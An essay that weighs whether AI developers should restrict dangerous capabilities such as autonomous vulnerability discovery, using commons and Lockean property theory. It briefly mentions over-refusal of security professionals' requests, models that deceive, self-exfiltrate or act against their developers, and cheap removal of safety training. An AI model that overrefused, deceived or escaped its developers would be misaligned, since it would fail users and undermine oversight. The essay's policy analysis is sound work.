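# Should AI developers restrict dangerous capabilities before rivals exploit them?

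## The decision a developer faces

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement, says the work was urgent because such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

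No rule required this decision, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that it did not stem from the company's own safety policy. Any developer that reaches a dangerous capability first faces a version of this choice. It can release the capability, restrict it or keep it entirely to itself, but in each case someone else may release something similar a few months later.

### Capabilities, dangerous ones, and rivals

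The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a capability in its glossary as a task or function that a system can perform, and how competently it does so under specific conditions. A model that can break into a network when it has internet access and hours of computing time may be close to harmless in a chat window, so a developer can sometimes limit a capability by restricting those conditions, without changing the model.

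A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would let a user, or the system itself, cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine: attacking computer systems, deceiving people, persuading and manipulating them, devising political strategy, acquiring or building weapons, planning over long horizons, building new AI systems, telling a test from real use, and spreading copies of itself outside its developer's control. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it acted against its developer's intentions. Extreme harm here means harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rule is deliberately pessimistic and leaves out how likely misuse is, which a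 developer usually can't know before release.

Companies also set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI labels capabilities "High" if they significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if they carry a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

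A capability can meet any of these definitions of dangerous and still be useful. The skill that lets an attacker find a security hole in an operating system also lets the maintainer find and close it. These good uses make the decision to restrict a capability difficult.

A rival is any other developer that could build the same capability, with or without comparable safeguards. Careful and careless rivals pose different problems, and the first developer often doesn't know which kind it faces. The *International AI Safety Report* treats any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models as a developer, so even a small team that modifies someone else's published model could be a rival.

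### Forms of restriction, from weakest to strongest

A restriction is any deliberate limit that a developer puts on a capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) separates the decision about how capable a system may become from the decision about who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. Debates about AI release tend to conflate the two. Most restrictions in use today concern access.

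The mildest option is to refuse certain requests. The developer trains the model to decline them, or runs a second program, a classifier, that blocks them. Everyone keeps access to the model and loses only some of its outputs. The developer can monitor how people use it and adjust the filter at any time. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that, in the years before Mythos Preview, the industry's standard approach became to test a model, add safeguards, and then release it. But a request to find the flaw in a piece of code looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. Many security professionals were running into high refusal rates by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

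Vetted access deals with that by looking at the person instead of the request. In April 2026 OpenAI began to put less weight on limiting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Approved defenders meet fewer refusals when they look for vulnerabilities, analyse malware or check a patch, but OpenAI still blocks work such as credential theft. Ordinary users get the general models with standard safeguards and, according to OpenAI's help pages, no access to its specialised cybersecurity models. Project Glasswing was a much narrower form of vetted access. The developer keeps a list of names, a record of use and the power to cut anyone off. It also has to decide who counts as a defender, and it can't fully control who uses the model because users can share credentials or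 a screen, as Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

Staged release delays full access to a capability. The developer may start with a few users and add more, or publish a weak version first and stronger ones later. OpenAI took the second approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. Solaiman records that the company released it in four sizes over nine months while OpenAI and outside partners studied possible harms. Staged release ranks above vetted access here because outsiders don't have the full version at all during the early stages, though the ranking is rough and the final stage restricts nothing. The developer can stop between stages, provided that nothing leaks. When Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) leaked 12 days after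 the first hosted release.

A developer that withholds a model uses it only internally, and outsiders may not even know that the model exists. The developer keeps complete control and all the benefit, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is acting out of caution or for commercial advantage. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* raised the prospect of companies routinely keeping their best models for themselves. Solaiman similarly worries that closed systems concentrate power in the few organisations rich enough to build them. Withholding also does not make a model safe, because thieves may still copy it and it may do damage where it runs. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use an early Mythos Preview widely, to gain assurance that the model would not harm the company's own systems.

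Removing the capability goes further, because it limits the developer as well. Shevlane and colleagues suggest changing the architecture, the training data or the training tasks, and they warn against superficial changes that only improve a model's score on the tests. A model that merely refuses still has the capability. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with published weights, for under $200 of computing. Removal, if it works, would leave much less for such tampering to uncover, but defenders would lose the capability too.

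The strongest restriction is not to train the model. A developer can delay a planned training run, pause one that has started, or settle for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues recommend studying weaker models beforehand for early warning signs. If the model is never trained, nobody can steal or misuse it. The developer can turn its staff and computers to other work, but it cannot use the model to look for flaws before an attacker does. Shevlane and colleagues also advise companies not to make hard promises to customers or investors about release dates, presumably because such promises would make it very hard to stop training.

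A developer can relax any of these restrictions later, but it may not be able to tighten them once it has released an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can copy, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it. While a developer hosts a model on its own servers, it can monitor and cap use, revoke access, update the safeguards or retire the model. Toh and Jain observe that it can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. This is a fairly strong reason to start strict when in doubt, but it concerns only the developer's own model. A restriction at one company does not stop another from building the same capability, much as one farmer's restraint on a shared field does not stop others from overusing it.

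### Hardin's pasture

An open-access commons is a resource that anyone may use and nobody has the right to keep others from using. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the standard account of what happens to such a resource, the ecologist Garrett Hardin describes a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. This may work well enough for centuries, because war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals below what the land can carry. Once those checks are gone, the herdsmen ruin the pasture by each sensibly pursuing his own gain.

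Suppose ten herders each keep 10 cows on a shared pasture, and each cow is worth $100 a year to its owner. The pasture is full, so each additional cow leaves less grass for the rest and lowers the value of every cow by $1. If one herder adds a cow, he has 11 cows worth $99 each, or $1,089, up from $1,000. He gains $89. The other nine herders lose $10 each, or $90 in all, so adding the cow pays him even though it leaves the group $1 poorer.

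The neighbours can do the same sum, and they add cows too.

| Cows per herder | Cows in all | Value of one cow | Value of each herd | Value of all herds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 11 | 110 | $90 | $990 | $9,900 |
| 15 | 150 | $50 | $750 | $7,500 |
| 18 | 180 | $20 | $360 | $3,600 |

Even with only ten herders grazing 18 cows each, a herder who adds a nineteenth comes out $1 ahead. On a true open-access commons, newcomers may bring cows too, and in this example they have a reason to keep coming until there are 200 animals and a cow is worth nothing.

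One herder can't save the pasture by cutting back alone. If he returns to 10 cows while the other nine herders keep 18 each, each cow is worth $28. He earns $280, which is $80 less than if he had kept 18. Each of the others earns $504 instead of $360 and now has reason to add more cows.

The table covers a single year, but overgrazing also wears out the ground and leaves less for later herders. Hardin's later encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, describes satellite photographs from 1974 that showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa. The patch was a fenced ranch. Its owners had divided it into five parts and grazed one each year, so each part had four years to recover. Outside the fence, on land open to all herds, the ground cover was gone.

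According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Tragedy of the commons*, some critics call Hardin's title a misnomer, because a commons originally belonged to a community and outsiders had no access to it. Hardin's argument applies to a pasture that anyone may enter, whereas a village that owns its pasture jointly can limit the number of cows and turn strangers away.

### Which goods run this risk

Two properties of the pasture produce the result. It is subtractable, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. (Economists also call such goods "rival", but this report uses that word only for competitors.) It is also hard to make excludable, which would require a way to keep people out at reasonable cost. Economists sort goods by these two properties.

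| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Subtractable** | Private good: a sandwich | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea |
| **Not subtractable** | Club good: a film on a subscription service | Public good: the light of a street lamp |

The tragedy needs both properties. If an extra cow took no grass from the others, nobody would have reason to object to it. If an owner or a village could cheaply keep cattle out, they could hold the herd at 100. A good can also move from one cell of the table to another, because exclusion depends on law and technology as much as on the good itself. A fence around the pasture, for example, makes it a private good. It is far from obvious where an AI capability belongs in this table, and much of the case for restricting first depends on the answer.

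The developer's decision depends partly on what it owes to later generations, who have no say in it and will live with any capability that can't be recalled after release. It also depends on competition. A developer that holds back may lose customers to a rival and do little to keep the capability from becoming available. If every developer reasons this way, the result may be what the *International AI Safety Report* calls a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut precautions step by step to gain an advantage.

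The remaining consideration, from the theory of property, is who may take control of a common resource. A developer that restricts a capability, hoping to keep it from others, is somewhat like a herder who fences a common pasture, and the herder's neighbours are entitled to ask what gave him the right. The philosopher David Schmidtz's answer for the pasture is that when a resource is scarce, leaving enough for those who come later may require someone to fence it.

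## The argument that scarcity obliges someone to take control first

### Locke's proviso and the cookie jar

The idea that someone might have a duty to fence a pasture grew out of an older question about how people come to own things. The English philosopher John Locke held in 1689 that people own themselves and their labour, so a person who works on an unowned thing, for instance by clearing a field, makes it hers. He attached a condition, which philosophers now call the Lockean proviso, that the new owner must leave "enough and as good" for others. His example was a man drinking from a river. However much he drinks, the next man loses nothing, because he still has a whole river of the same water.

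Makovi (2015), in *The "Self-Defeating Morality" of the Lockean Proviso*, points out that Locke explained at length why labour gives a person a claim, but barely explained why that claim should depend on what remains for others. One reason it should is that an unowned field is an open-access commons, and original appropriation (taking control of something unowned and claiming the right to exclude others) ends everyone else's liberty to use it without permission. Schmidtz, in *The Institution of Property* (1994, revised 2002), takes the point of the proviso to be that such a claim can stand if it makes nobody else worse off. Like most theorists, he counts people not yet born among the others.

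A river is an easy case because there is so much of it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that the world holds only finitely many things, so every taking leaves less for others, and on a literal reading of Locke's proviso nobody could ever come to own anything. Jeremy Waldron argued that if people live where no taking would leave enough for others, and the proviso binds them strictly, their only legitimate option is to starve. He took this as a reason to doubt that Locke meant it as a strict requirement. Virginia Held thought that in a crowded world with scarce resources people could almost never satisfy it. Schmidtz quotes six philosophers who make this kind of argument and compares their picture to a cookie jar, where taking a cookie must leave fewer behind.

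### The reef

He thinks the picture is wrong about taking and also about leaving things alone.

When someone appropriates unowned land, less is left for others to appropriate. But there may still be more for others to own, because owners grow crops and build things, then trade them. So appropriation need not be a zero-sum game, in which one person's gain is another's loss. Schmidtz's example is Jamestown, the English colony founded in Virginia in 1607, where two thirds of the first 104 settlers died before their first winter. The poorest Americans now live decades longer than those settlers. This part of the reply is rather loose, because much of that improvement came from medicine and technology, and Schmidtz doesn't try to work out how much appropriation explains.

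His argument about leaving things alone is stronger. People in the Philippines and Tonga used to fish their coral reefs with lures and traps. Then some began pouring bleach into the water, which suffocates the fish so that they float to the surface. Others use dynamite. Both methods also kill the coral, and a dead reef is no longer a home for fish.

Schmidtz argues that the fishers already think of their children. A fisher who leaves his share of the fish in the water would like his children to have it, but the next blast-fisher takes it instead. He is free to stop destroying the reef himself, but he can't save it unless he can keep the blast-fishers out. Schmidtz considers it secondary whether he does that alone or as part of a group.

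When someone complains that an appropriation doesn't leave enough and as good for others, Schmidtz asks, "compared to what?" Suppose a reef once fed 100 families. Dynamite has cut the number to 40, and at the present rate the reef will feed nobody in five years. Ten of the 40 families close off the reef, ban explosives, let 20 others keep fishing with lines, and exclude the remaining ten.

| State of the reef | Families it feeds besides the ten |
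|---|---|
| Before dynamite | 90 |
| Today, open to all | 30 |
| After the closure | 20 |
| In five years, if it stays open | 0 |

The ten families have left less for others than the reef offered in the past or offers today, but more than it will offer if it stays open. Schmidtz thinks the future reef matters most, because nobody can keep an open reef in its present state just by leaving it alone.

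In *When is Original Appropriation Required?* (1990), he had argued that the proviso may sometimes require people to take scarce goods out of the commons. By 1994 he had dropped the "sometimes" and held that the proviso permits appropriation while a resource is plentiful but requires it once use exceeds what the resource can renew. The duty becomes more urgent as the resource becomes scarcer.

Schmidtz takes his historical case from the economist Harold Demsetz, who wrote in 1967 about the peoples of the Labrador peninsula. For generations they hunted wherever they liked, which did no damage because they were few and game was plentiful. Then European demand made furs valuable, hunting increased sharply and the animals began to dwindle. Clans responded by marking out family plots. Beavers and otters tend not to wander far, so a family that controlled a plot also controlled the animals on it.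 Schmidtz argues that the fur trade turned a permission to appropriate into a duty.

### The argument step by step

Schmidtz doesn't number his steps, but he seems to need four premises to reach his conclusion. Each has a counterpart for a dangerous capability.

| | The reef | A dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If anyone may fish the reef by any method, fishers will ruin it. | If anyone may build and release the capability, its users will ruin something that others depend on, such as the security of shared software. |
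| 2 | A fisher who abstains does not save the reef, because others take the fish. | A developer that holds back does not prevent the harm, because a rival releases the capability instead. |
| 3 | Someone, alone or with others, can keep the blast-fishers out. | Some developer, alone or with others, can stop careless rivals from building or releasing the capability. |
| 4 | Today's fishers owe later people enough and as good. | Today's developers owe later people a world about as secure as the one they have now. |
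| 5 | So whoever can keep the blast-fishers out must do so. | So whoever can stop the careless rivals must do so. |

The translation is less exact than the table makes it look. Fishing eventually depletes the fish, but using a model to find software flaws doesn't deplete the model. It could instead ruin the security of the software, which makes the capability more like the dynamite than the reef. To do what the ten families did, a developer would have to keep the capability out of other people's hands everywhere, which is probably harder than guarding one stretch of water. Someone also has to show that open use would ruin something, because the duty to take control exists only if there is scarcity.

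The claim that holding back is futile looks weaker for AI than for fishing. Any fisher with a boat and a stick of dynamite can replace one who abstains, so one fisher's restraint barely delays the reef's destruction. But few companies can build the most capable AI models. If the leader holds back, the next company may need months to catch up, and defenders may be able to use that time well.

The premise about later people carries over with the least change, provided that anyone can owe anything to people who don't exist yet. The conclusion needs an addition in both columns, because a man who drove off the blast-fishers and then dynamited the reef himself would satisfy the last row as written. Schmidtz clearly has in mind an owner who looks after the reef, and a developer that stopped its rivals would likewise have to be careful with its own copy.

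### The developer as the abstaining fisher

The premise that someone can exclude the others is the hardest to defend. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview left rivals free to build the same capability, as does every other form of restriction, from refusing a request to cancelling a training run. A developer that only restricts its own model is like a fisher who chooses not to use dynamite while others still can. His restraint may be decent, but Schmidtz's main point is that it doesn't save the reef.

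A developer hardly needs Locke's proviso to justify withholding its own model. Vallentyne (2007), in *On Original Appropriation*, believes that the proviso limits what people may take from nature and does not apply to things they have created. A developer created its model, so on this view it may withhold it without leaving enough for others. But this right covers only that model. If a rival trains a second one, the first developer has no special claim to it.

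The Labrador solution worked partly because beavers stay in one place. Schmidtz warns that dividing up a fishing ground may achieve little if the fish migrate, because each owner then has a reason to catch as many as possible before they leave. Knowledge of how to build a capability also spreads, so it is more like the fish.

If nobody can exclude the others, the remaining premises may even favour the opposite conclusion. A fisher who can't keep others off the reef, and expects it to die whatever he does, may decide to get some fish for his own children while there are any. Schmidtz describes fishers who reason this way. If others will take anyway, Krier (1992) asks in *The Tragedy of the Commons, Part Two*, "should not one take first?" A developer could ask the same about releasing a model before its rivals do. Schmidtz plainly isn't recommending dynamite, but his choice of comparison makes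 it awkward for him to condemn it, because one more explosion leaves later people only slightly worse off than they would otherwise have been.

He could reply that fishers may act as a group. A developer that can't exclude its rivals on its own might still have a duty to help organise their exclusion, by agreement or by law. Krier, a law professor, illustrates the difficulty with a forest where anyone may cut wood. If B pays A not to fell a tree, A's promise binds only A, so B has to pay everyone else as well, and each of them can hold out for a high price. Other people who love trees would rather let B pay, since they can enjoy the tree without contributing.

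Hardin's remedy for such situations was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon." Krier objects that people who could agree on that could probably have agreed to restrain themselves without it. He finds the same gap in Demsetz, who thought property rights develop when the waste of a commons becomes intolerable but didn't explain how people who can't cooperate set them up. When Krier raised this with him, Demsetz replied that this was why he had called his article "Toward a Theory of Property Rights". Appointing a guard doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to watch the guard.

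This objection is serious but incomplete, since some groups do manage to shut others out. Krier himself observes that small groups coordinate more easily than large ones. That gives some hope for coordination on AI while only a handful of companies can reach a capability, but much less once someone publishes an open-weight model that any small team can modify.

People can also help the commons without excluding anyone. By some estimates, as few as 3,000 to 5,000 Atlantic green turtles remained in the wild in 1968, when a group of entrepreneurs and scientists founded Cayman Turtle Farm. As few as one wild hatchling in a thousand reaches adulthood, but well over half did on the farm. At its peak the farm was raising more than 100,000 turtles. It released 1% of its hatchlings into the sea at ten months old, when they had a decent chance of surviving. It had no power over people who hunted turtles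 elsewhere. Schmidtz uses the farm to show that people may have to take something out of the commons to preserve it.

A developer that withholds a model from the public and uses it to find and repair software flaws is more like the turtle farm than the abstaining fisher, because each repair makes shared software a little safer even if a rival catches up the next month. This seems to be the best case for Project Glasswing in Schmidtz's terms, but it supports defensive use more directly than restriction. Restricting access helps only by giving the repairs a head start, so the comparison would not justify a developer that withheld its model and repaired nothing.

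The farm's later history shows the danger of crude rules. In 1978 the United States published final endangered-species regulations that exempted captive-bred animals of other species but not turtles. The farm lost its American customers and its route to world markets through Miami. A broad ban on a dangerous capability could likewise stop people from using it for repairs.

### Who may take control

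Even if one developer could shut out its rivals, a duty for someone to take control would not mean that this developer should be the one to do it.

Schmidtz distinguishes the rules for claiming unowned things from particular claims made under them, comparing the rules to a game and each claim to a move. A move may look arbitrary or even unconscionable and still be valid, because the game as a whole makes people better off. He cites the legal scholar Carol Rose, who defends the rule that a thing belongs to whoever first takes possession of it openly, on the grounds that the rule encourages discovery and minimizes disputes. On this view, the first taker doesn't have to be wise or deserving.

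But there is no such game for AI capabilities, since no settled rule gives the first company to reach one any authority over the second. Schmidtz accepts that the same moves would carry no weight without institutions. A developer that tries to decide what others may build is in roughly that position.

Vallentyne shows that people may have grounds to complain when someone takes an unowned thing, though some libertarians would answer that they have none, since nobody had a right to it. Everyone may use an unowned thing, but that doesn't settle the moral question of when one person can end that liberty for the rest. She might need only to stake a claim, or she might also have to leave enough and as good for others, or even get the king's approval. Suppose A waters a wild apple tree and goes away, then returns to find B picking the apples and drives B off by force. A was enforcing her right if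 she had come to own the tree, but otherwise she violated B's. A developer that forced a rival to stop work on a capability would be in A's position, and it couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had owned the capability.

A developer that shuts out only some of its rivals may accomplish little, because a single careless rival could be enough to do the harm. Effective exclusion might therefore have to be close to total, but shutting out every rival seems to take more than the proviso allows. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that one person could not permissibly appropriate the total supply of a good at the beginning. *The Lockean Enough-and-as-Good Proviso* (2012) argues that the Lockean theory rests on people dealing with one another as free and equal, not as subject to one another's arbitrary will, and that Lockeans have yet to show how to apply the proviso without undermining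 this. A company that alone decides who may use an important capability has a great deal of arbitrary power, even if it means well.

The hunters of Labrador suggest a partial answer. Clans claimed the furs on their plots but left the meat open to all, because there was still plenty of it. A stranger could kill and eat a beaver on another clan's land if he left the pelt where the owners would find it. Schmidtz admires the rule because it made property only of what had become scarce. By analogy, a developer would restrict only the harmful uses, which falls well short of taking the total supply. It's not clear how far this can go for software flaws, because the harmful use is hard to separate from the useful one. Attackers and defenders both start by looking for the flaw.

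### The people who lose in the meantime

Some of Locke's readers think that appropriation automatically satisfies the proviso, in which case the proviso never forbids it. Tom Palmer, for example, concludes that appropriation itself leaves enough and as good, because Locke wrote that a person who appropriates land by his labour increases "the common stock of mankind".

Makovi replies that this holds only over time. At the moment of taking, the supply is fixed, so whatever one person takes is lost to everyone else. Appropriation can increase the supply later by preventing ruin. In the reef example, the ten families who were shut out lose their fish today. They might benefit in five years if the others let them back in or sell them fish, but a family that plans to move away next year will not.

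Restricting an AI capability can harm people who aren't on the developer's access list. Someone who maintains a small piece of software, for example, can't use the model to check it. If an attacker finds a flaw first by other means, the restriction has harmed the maintainer. This disadvantage begins on the first day, while the benefit comes later and may never come if rivals catch up before the people on the list finish their repairs.

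Preston Werner raises a different objection to Schmidtz. He imagines that some people appropriate part of a plentiful resource, and a tsunami then destroys what the others were relying on. Overuse played no part in the loss, so the owners can't claim that their appropriation averted a tragedy of the commons. Makovi answers that such cases wouldn't come up, because nobody bothers to claim something plentiful that they expect to stay plentiful. That may be true of wells and fruit trees, but software companies have an obvious commercial reason to keep others away from things that cost almost nothing to copy. If open use of a capability would ruin nothing, Schmidtz's argument gives its developer no duty to restrict it.

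Makovi concludes that the proviso is self-defeating, because people have a reason to create property only when resources are scarce, and by then nobody can take a share and still leave enough for others. He would drop the proviso and keep the rest of Locke's theory. A developer might welcome the extra freedom, but dropping the proviso would also remove the duty to take control, because Schmidtz derives that duty from it.

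Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, keeps the proviso and reads it very strictly, so that an appropriation fails if it leaves even one person worse off. Suppose that closing a fishpond prevents overfishing and benefits almost everyone who uses it, but one person wants fish only for the next few weeks and would have been better off if the pond had stayed open. For Spafford, that person's loss is enough to block the appropriation. Few policies could pass such a test, and someone who cares mainly about the general result will probably think it too strict.

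He has a second objection that doesn't depend on counting every loser. An owner may waive her rights selectively. In his example, an explorer claims a waterfall where a hiker wants to swim every morning. Keeping the hiker out altogether would benefit her, because her sunscreen would spoil the only drinking water and she would rather have clean water than swim. But the explorer could let her swim once, which is enough to make the water taste of soap, and then forbid her to swim again. She would then have neither clean water nor her daily swim. So an owner can use the power to exclude for purposes other than the good one that justified it. A developer with a list of approved users could admit its paying customers and business partners and keep out a competing security company, while saying that the list exists for safety.

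Spafford measures these losses against a world in which the appropriator never existed. In the case of AI, outsiders who can't use a withheld model are roughly where they would have been if its developer had never existed, so by this standard withholding it does them no wrong. But if the developer also prevents a rival from releasing a model, outsiders lose something they would otherwise have had. Withholding one's own model is therefore easier to justify than blocking a rival's, yet Schmidtz's argument requires excluding rivals.

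Egalitarian readings of the proviso allow appropriation under certain conditions. Hillel Steiner holds that each person may take an equal share of natural resources, and on a common interpretation of his view, anyone who takes more must compensate the others. Michael Otsuka requires appropriators to leave enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. Neither rule transfers exactly to AI, because developers make capabilities out of more than natural resources. Still, the general idea is that whoever takes control owes something to the people shut out. A developer could meet part of that obligation by publishing the repairs it makes.

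In *Enough and as Good*, Kogelmann and Ogden (2018) compare the equal-share rule with a much looser one, using a mathematical model of households that claim land over successive periods. In the short run there is a trade-off, because later households can't claim land that early ones have claimed and improved. Over a long enough period, every household does better under the looser rule, even if a single household takes all the land at the start. The equal-share rule still does worse when compensation is added. Unclaimed land in the model lies idle, and they expect the result would be stronger if it deteriorated.

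That supports taking control early, but the gain comes from owners who use the land. A developer that restricts a capability and doesn't use it is like a landlord who fences a field and leaves it fallow. A long-run gain may also be no help if a rival will have the same capability within months.

### Control that need not be private

Schmidtz defends a right to exclude, which a commune or a national park can hold as well as a landowner. His argument does not show that control should be private, and he does not claim that it does. He favours private property in many settings and thinks that the history of Jamestown supports this view. The colony at first guaranteed settlers equal shares of the produce whether or not they worked, and people starved while they waited for someone else to plant. After the governor assigned individual plots in 1614, productivity reportedly rose sevenfold. But the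 Hutterites, a religious group who hold their farms in common, have maintained their communities since the sixteenth century. They divide any settlement that reaches 120 people, and they eat and worship together, so everyone soon knows who isn't working. They also exclude outsiders. Christmas (2019), in *Ambidextrous Lockeanism*, likewise argues that Locke's principles often lead to some form of commons.

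The best arrangement depends on how far an action's effects spread. Schmidtz takes this point from the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who distinguishes small events, such as growing a tomato plant, from medium ones, such as damming a stream to make a duck pond, and large ones, such as sending fumes up a factory chimney. Private ownership works well for the tomatoes because the effects stay on the owner's land. It usually works for the pond too, since only a few neighbours have to agree. It works less well for the fumes, which drift over people who have never met the factory's owner and may not be able to trace them to their source.

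The effects of a dangerous capability, like those of fumes, can spread widely. An attacker in one country can use a model built in a second to break into a hospital's computers in a third. Ellickson finds no general answer to which mix of private and public control works best for effects that spread this far, and Schmidtz agrees. Schmidtz adds that most of the trouble arises where existing laws and customs don't yet settle who has the right of way.

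## Whether a capability can be used up

Schmidtz's duty to take control begins when people take more from a resource than it can renew. So a developer can have this duty only if users of a dangerous capability could overuse some resource in this way. Economists have one standard model for stocks that regrow and another for stocks that don't. A capability fits neither model, although it affects several things that do get used up.

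### Fish and ore

The usual model of a fishery is:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − H

Here S is the stock of fish, say in tonnes, and dS/dt is its rate of change. K is the largest stock the water can support, r is the yearly growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful, and H is the yearly catch. As S approaches K, the factor (1 − S/K) shrinks and growth slows, stopping when S reaches K.

Suppose r is 0.5 and K is 1,000.

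| Stock (tonnes) | Yearly growth before fishing (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 45 |
| 250 | 94 |
| 500 | 125 |
| 750 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

A small stock grows slowly because few fish are left to breed, and a full stock grows slowly because there is no spare food. Growth peaks at half of K, where it is 0.5 × 500 × 0.5 = 125 tonnes a year, the largest catch that fishers can take every year.

If fishers take 150 tonnes a year, the stock shrinks by at least 25 tonnes every year, and even a reef that started full is empty after about 21 years. A smaller catch can also be too much if the stock is already low. With 250 tonnes left, a catch of 100 tonnes a year empties the reef, while a catch of 90 lets it recover. Fishers who give up 10 tonnes a year can therefore save the fishery, provided nobody else takes those 10 tonnes.

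Iron ore doesn't regrow, so no rate of mining can last forever, and the only choice is how fast to use the ore up. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out how fast a competitive market would do so. His rule is that the value of ore in the ground, meaning its price minus the cost of digging it out, rises at the rate of interest. If the value rose more slowly, owners would do better to dig up and sell everything now and put the money in the bank, and if it rose faster, they would leave the ore in the ground.

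Suppose a mine has 100 tonnes of ore to sell over two years, digging costs nothing, and the interest rate is 10%. The price in each year is $200 minus $1 for every tonne sold that year. The owners sell about 57 tonnes in the first year at $143 and 43 in the second at $157, a price 10% higher. They leave 43 tonnes for later out of self-interest, but only because the ore will still be theirs next year. If the neighbours could dig it up in the meantime, the owners would be in no better position than Schmidtz's abstaining fisher.

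### How a capability differs

Using a model doesn't deplete it. Its parameters are the same after a million searches for software flaws as they were before. The searches do take computing time, and the operator of a busy data centre may have to turn customers away, but building more machines ends that shortage.

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing compared with training it. Others can also reach the same capability without copying anything. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a preprint partly from the US standards agency NIST, collected more than 50,000 sources on what AI systems had done with flaws in real software. They conclude that by October 2025, before the restricted models of 2026 appeared, such systems could find, confirm and patch flaws without human help. Within months, open-weight models could find and confirm flaws with comparable autonomy.

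The number of people and organizations with a capability rarely falls. A company may retire a model or go bankrupt, but its engineers still know how they built it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can control how many people have them. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, and Silicon UK quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

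Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example of how releasing a model openly can make misuse harder to stop. When people used Microsoft's closed image generator to make fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift, the company quickly fixed the problem, which nobody could have done with an open model.

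Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless opposed rushing to restrict open models. They had found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones did, and they thought AI was helping defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. That evidence is now two years old, and the open models that Lbath and colleagues describe can do much more. Still, the harm from an open model doesn't have to be permanent, even though access to it can't be revoked. An open-weight model from 2026 will find the same kinds of flaw in 2036, but by then maintainers may have used stronger models to remove most of them.

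A capability therefore has no sustainable yield. Using it does not deplete it, and a developer that leaves its model idle for a year does not leave any more of the capability for those who come later. Hotelling's mine owner can also expect the ore to gain value while he waits. A developer that is the only one with a capability should probably expect it to lose value, since the developer loses its advantage when the next company catches up. This gives it a commercial reason to sell early.

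Competition can end badly even when there is nothing to deplete. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy. They describe the predicament of Hardin's herders, including the difficulty of enforcing any agreement to hold back, but they don't include a shared stock. Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five, though it is open to dispute whether racing is each developer's best strategy whatever others do. Even if he is right, he has shown only that developers may get stuck in a bad race, whereas Schmidtz's argument requires something that later people will have less of.

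### What does run down

There are at least four candidates.

| | Is it finite? | Does it regrow? | Who depletes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Yes | No | Any holder who leaks |
| Defenders' remaining time | Yes | No | Nobody has to, but leaks and fast rivals shorten it |
| Trust in recordings and documents | Yes, though nobody can count it | Perhaps slowly | Forgers, and people who dismiss real evidence as fake |
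| Unpatched software flaws | Disputed | Yes, as people write new code | Maintainers who repair them |

A developer whose training method leaks loses that secret permanently, because it can't make its rivals forget the method or cancel it as a bank can cancel a leaked password. Suppose five companies know the method and each has a 10% chance of leaking it in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that the secret survives the year is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

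| Companies that know the secret | Chance that it survives 1 year | Chance that it survives 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

The secret is somewhat more likely to last if the companies' risks of a leak tend to coincide, for example because they rely on the same cloud provider. But a leak from any one of them still ends the secret for all. If one of the five became leakproof, the chance of the secret surviving the first year would rise only from 0.59 to 0.66. Keeping the number of holders small helps more, and it helps most at the start. Even if nothing leaks, someone can work out the method independently, and a developer that announces a new capability tells its rivals that it can be done.

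The time defenders have left passes whether or not they use it, so they can't save it for later as a fisher can by leaving fish in the water. Rivals and leaks shorten that time. A restriction may lengthen it, by an amount that depends on how quickly others catch up.

Repairing flaws faster can reduce exposure as much as giving defenders more time. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) measures exposure as the time defenders take to repair a flaw minus the time attackers take to build a working attack. If a repair takes 60 days and an attack takes 40, the system is exposed for 20 days. If AI lets attackers work four times as fast, the attack takes 10 days and the system is exposed for 50. Defenders could bring exposure back to 20 days by repairing the flaw in 30.

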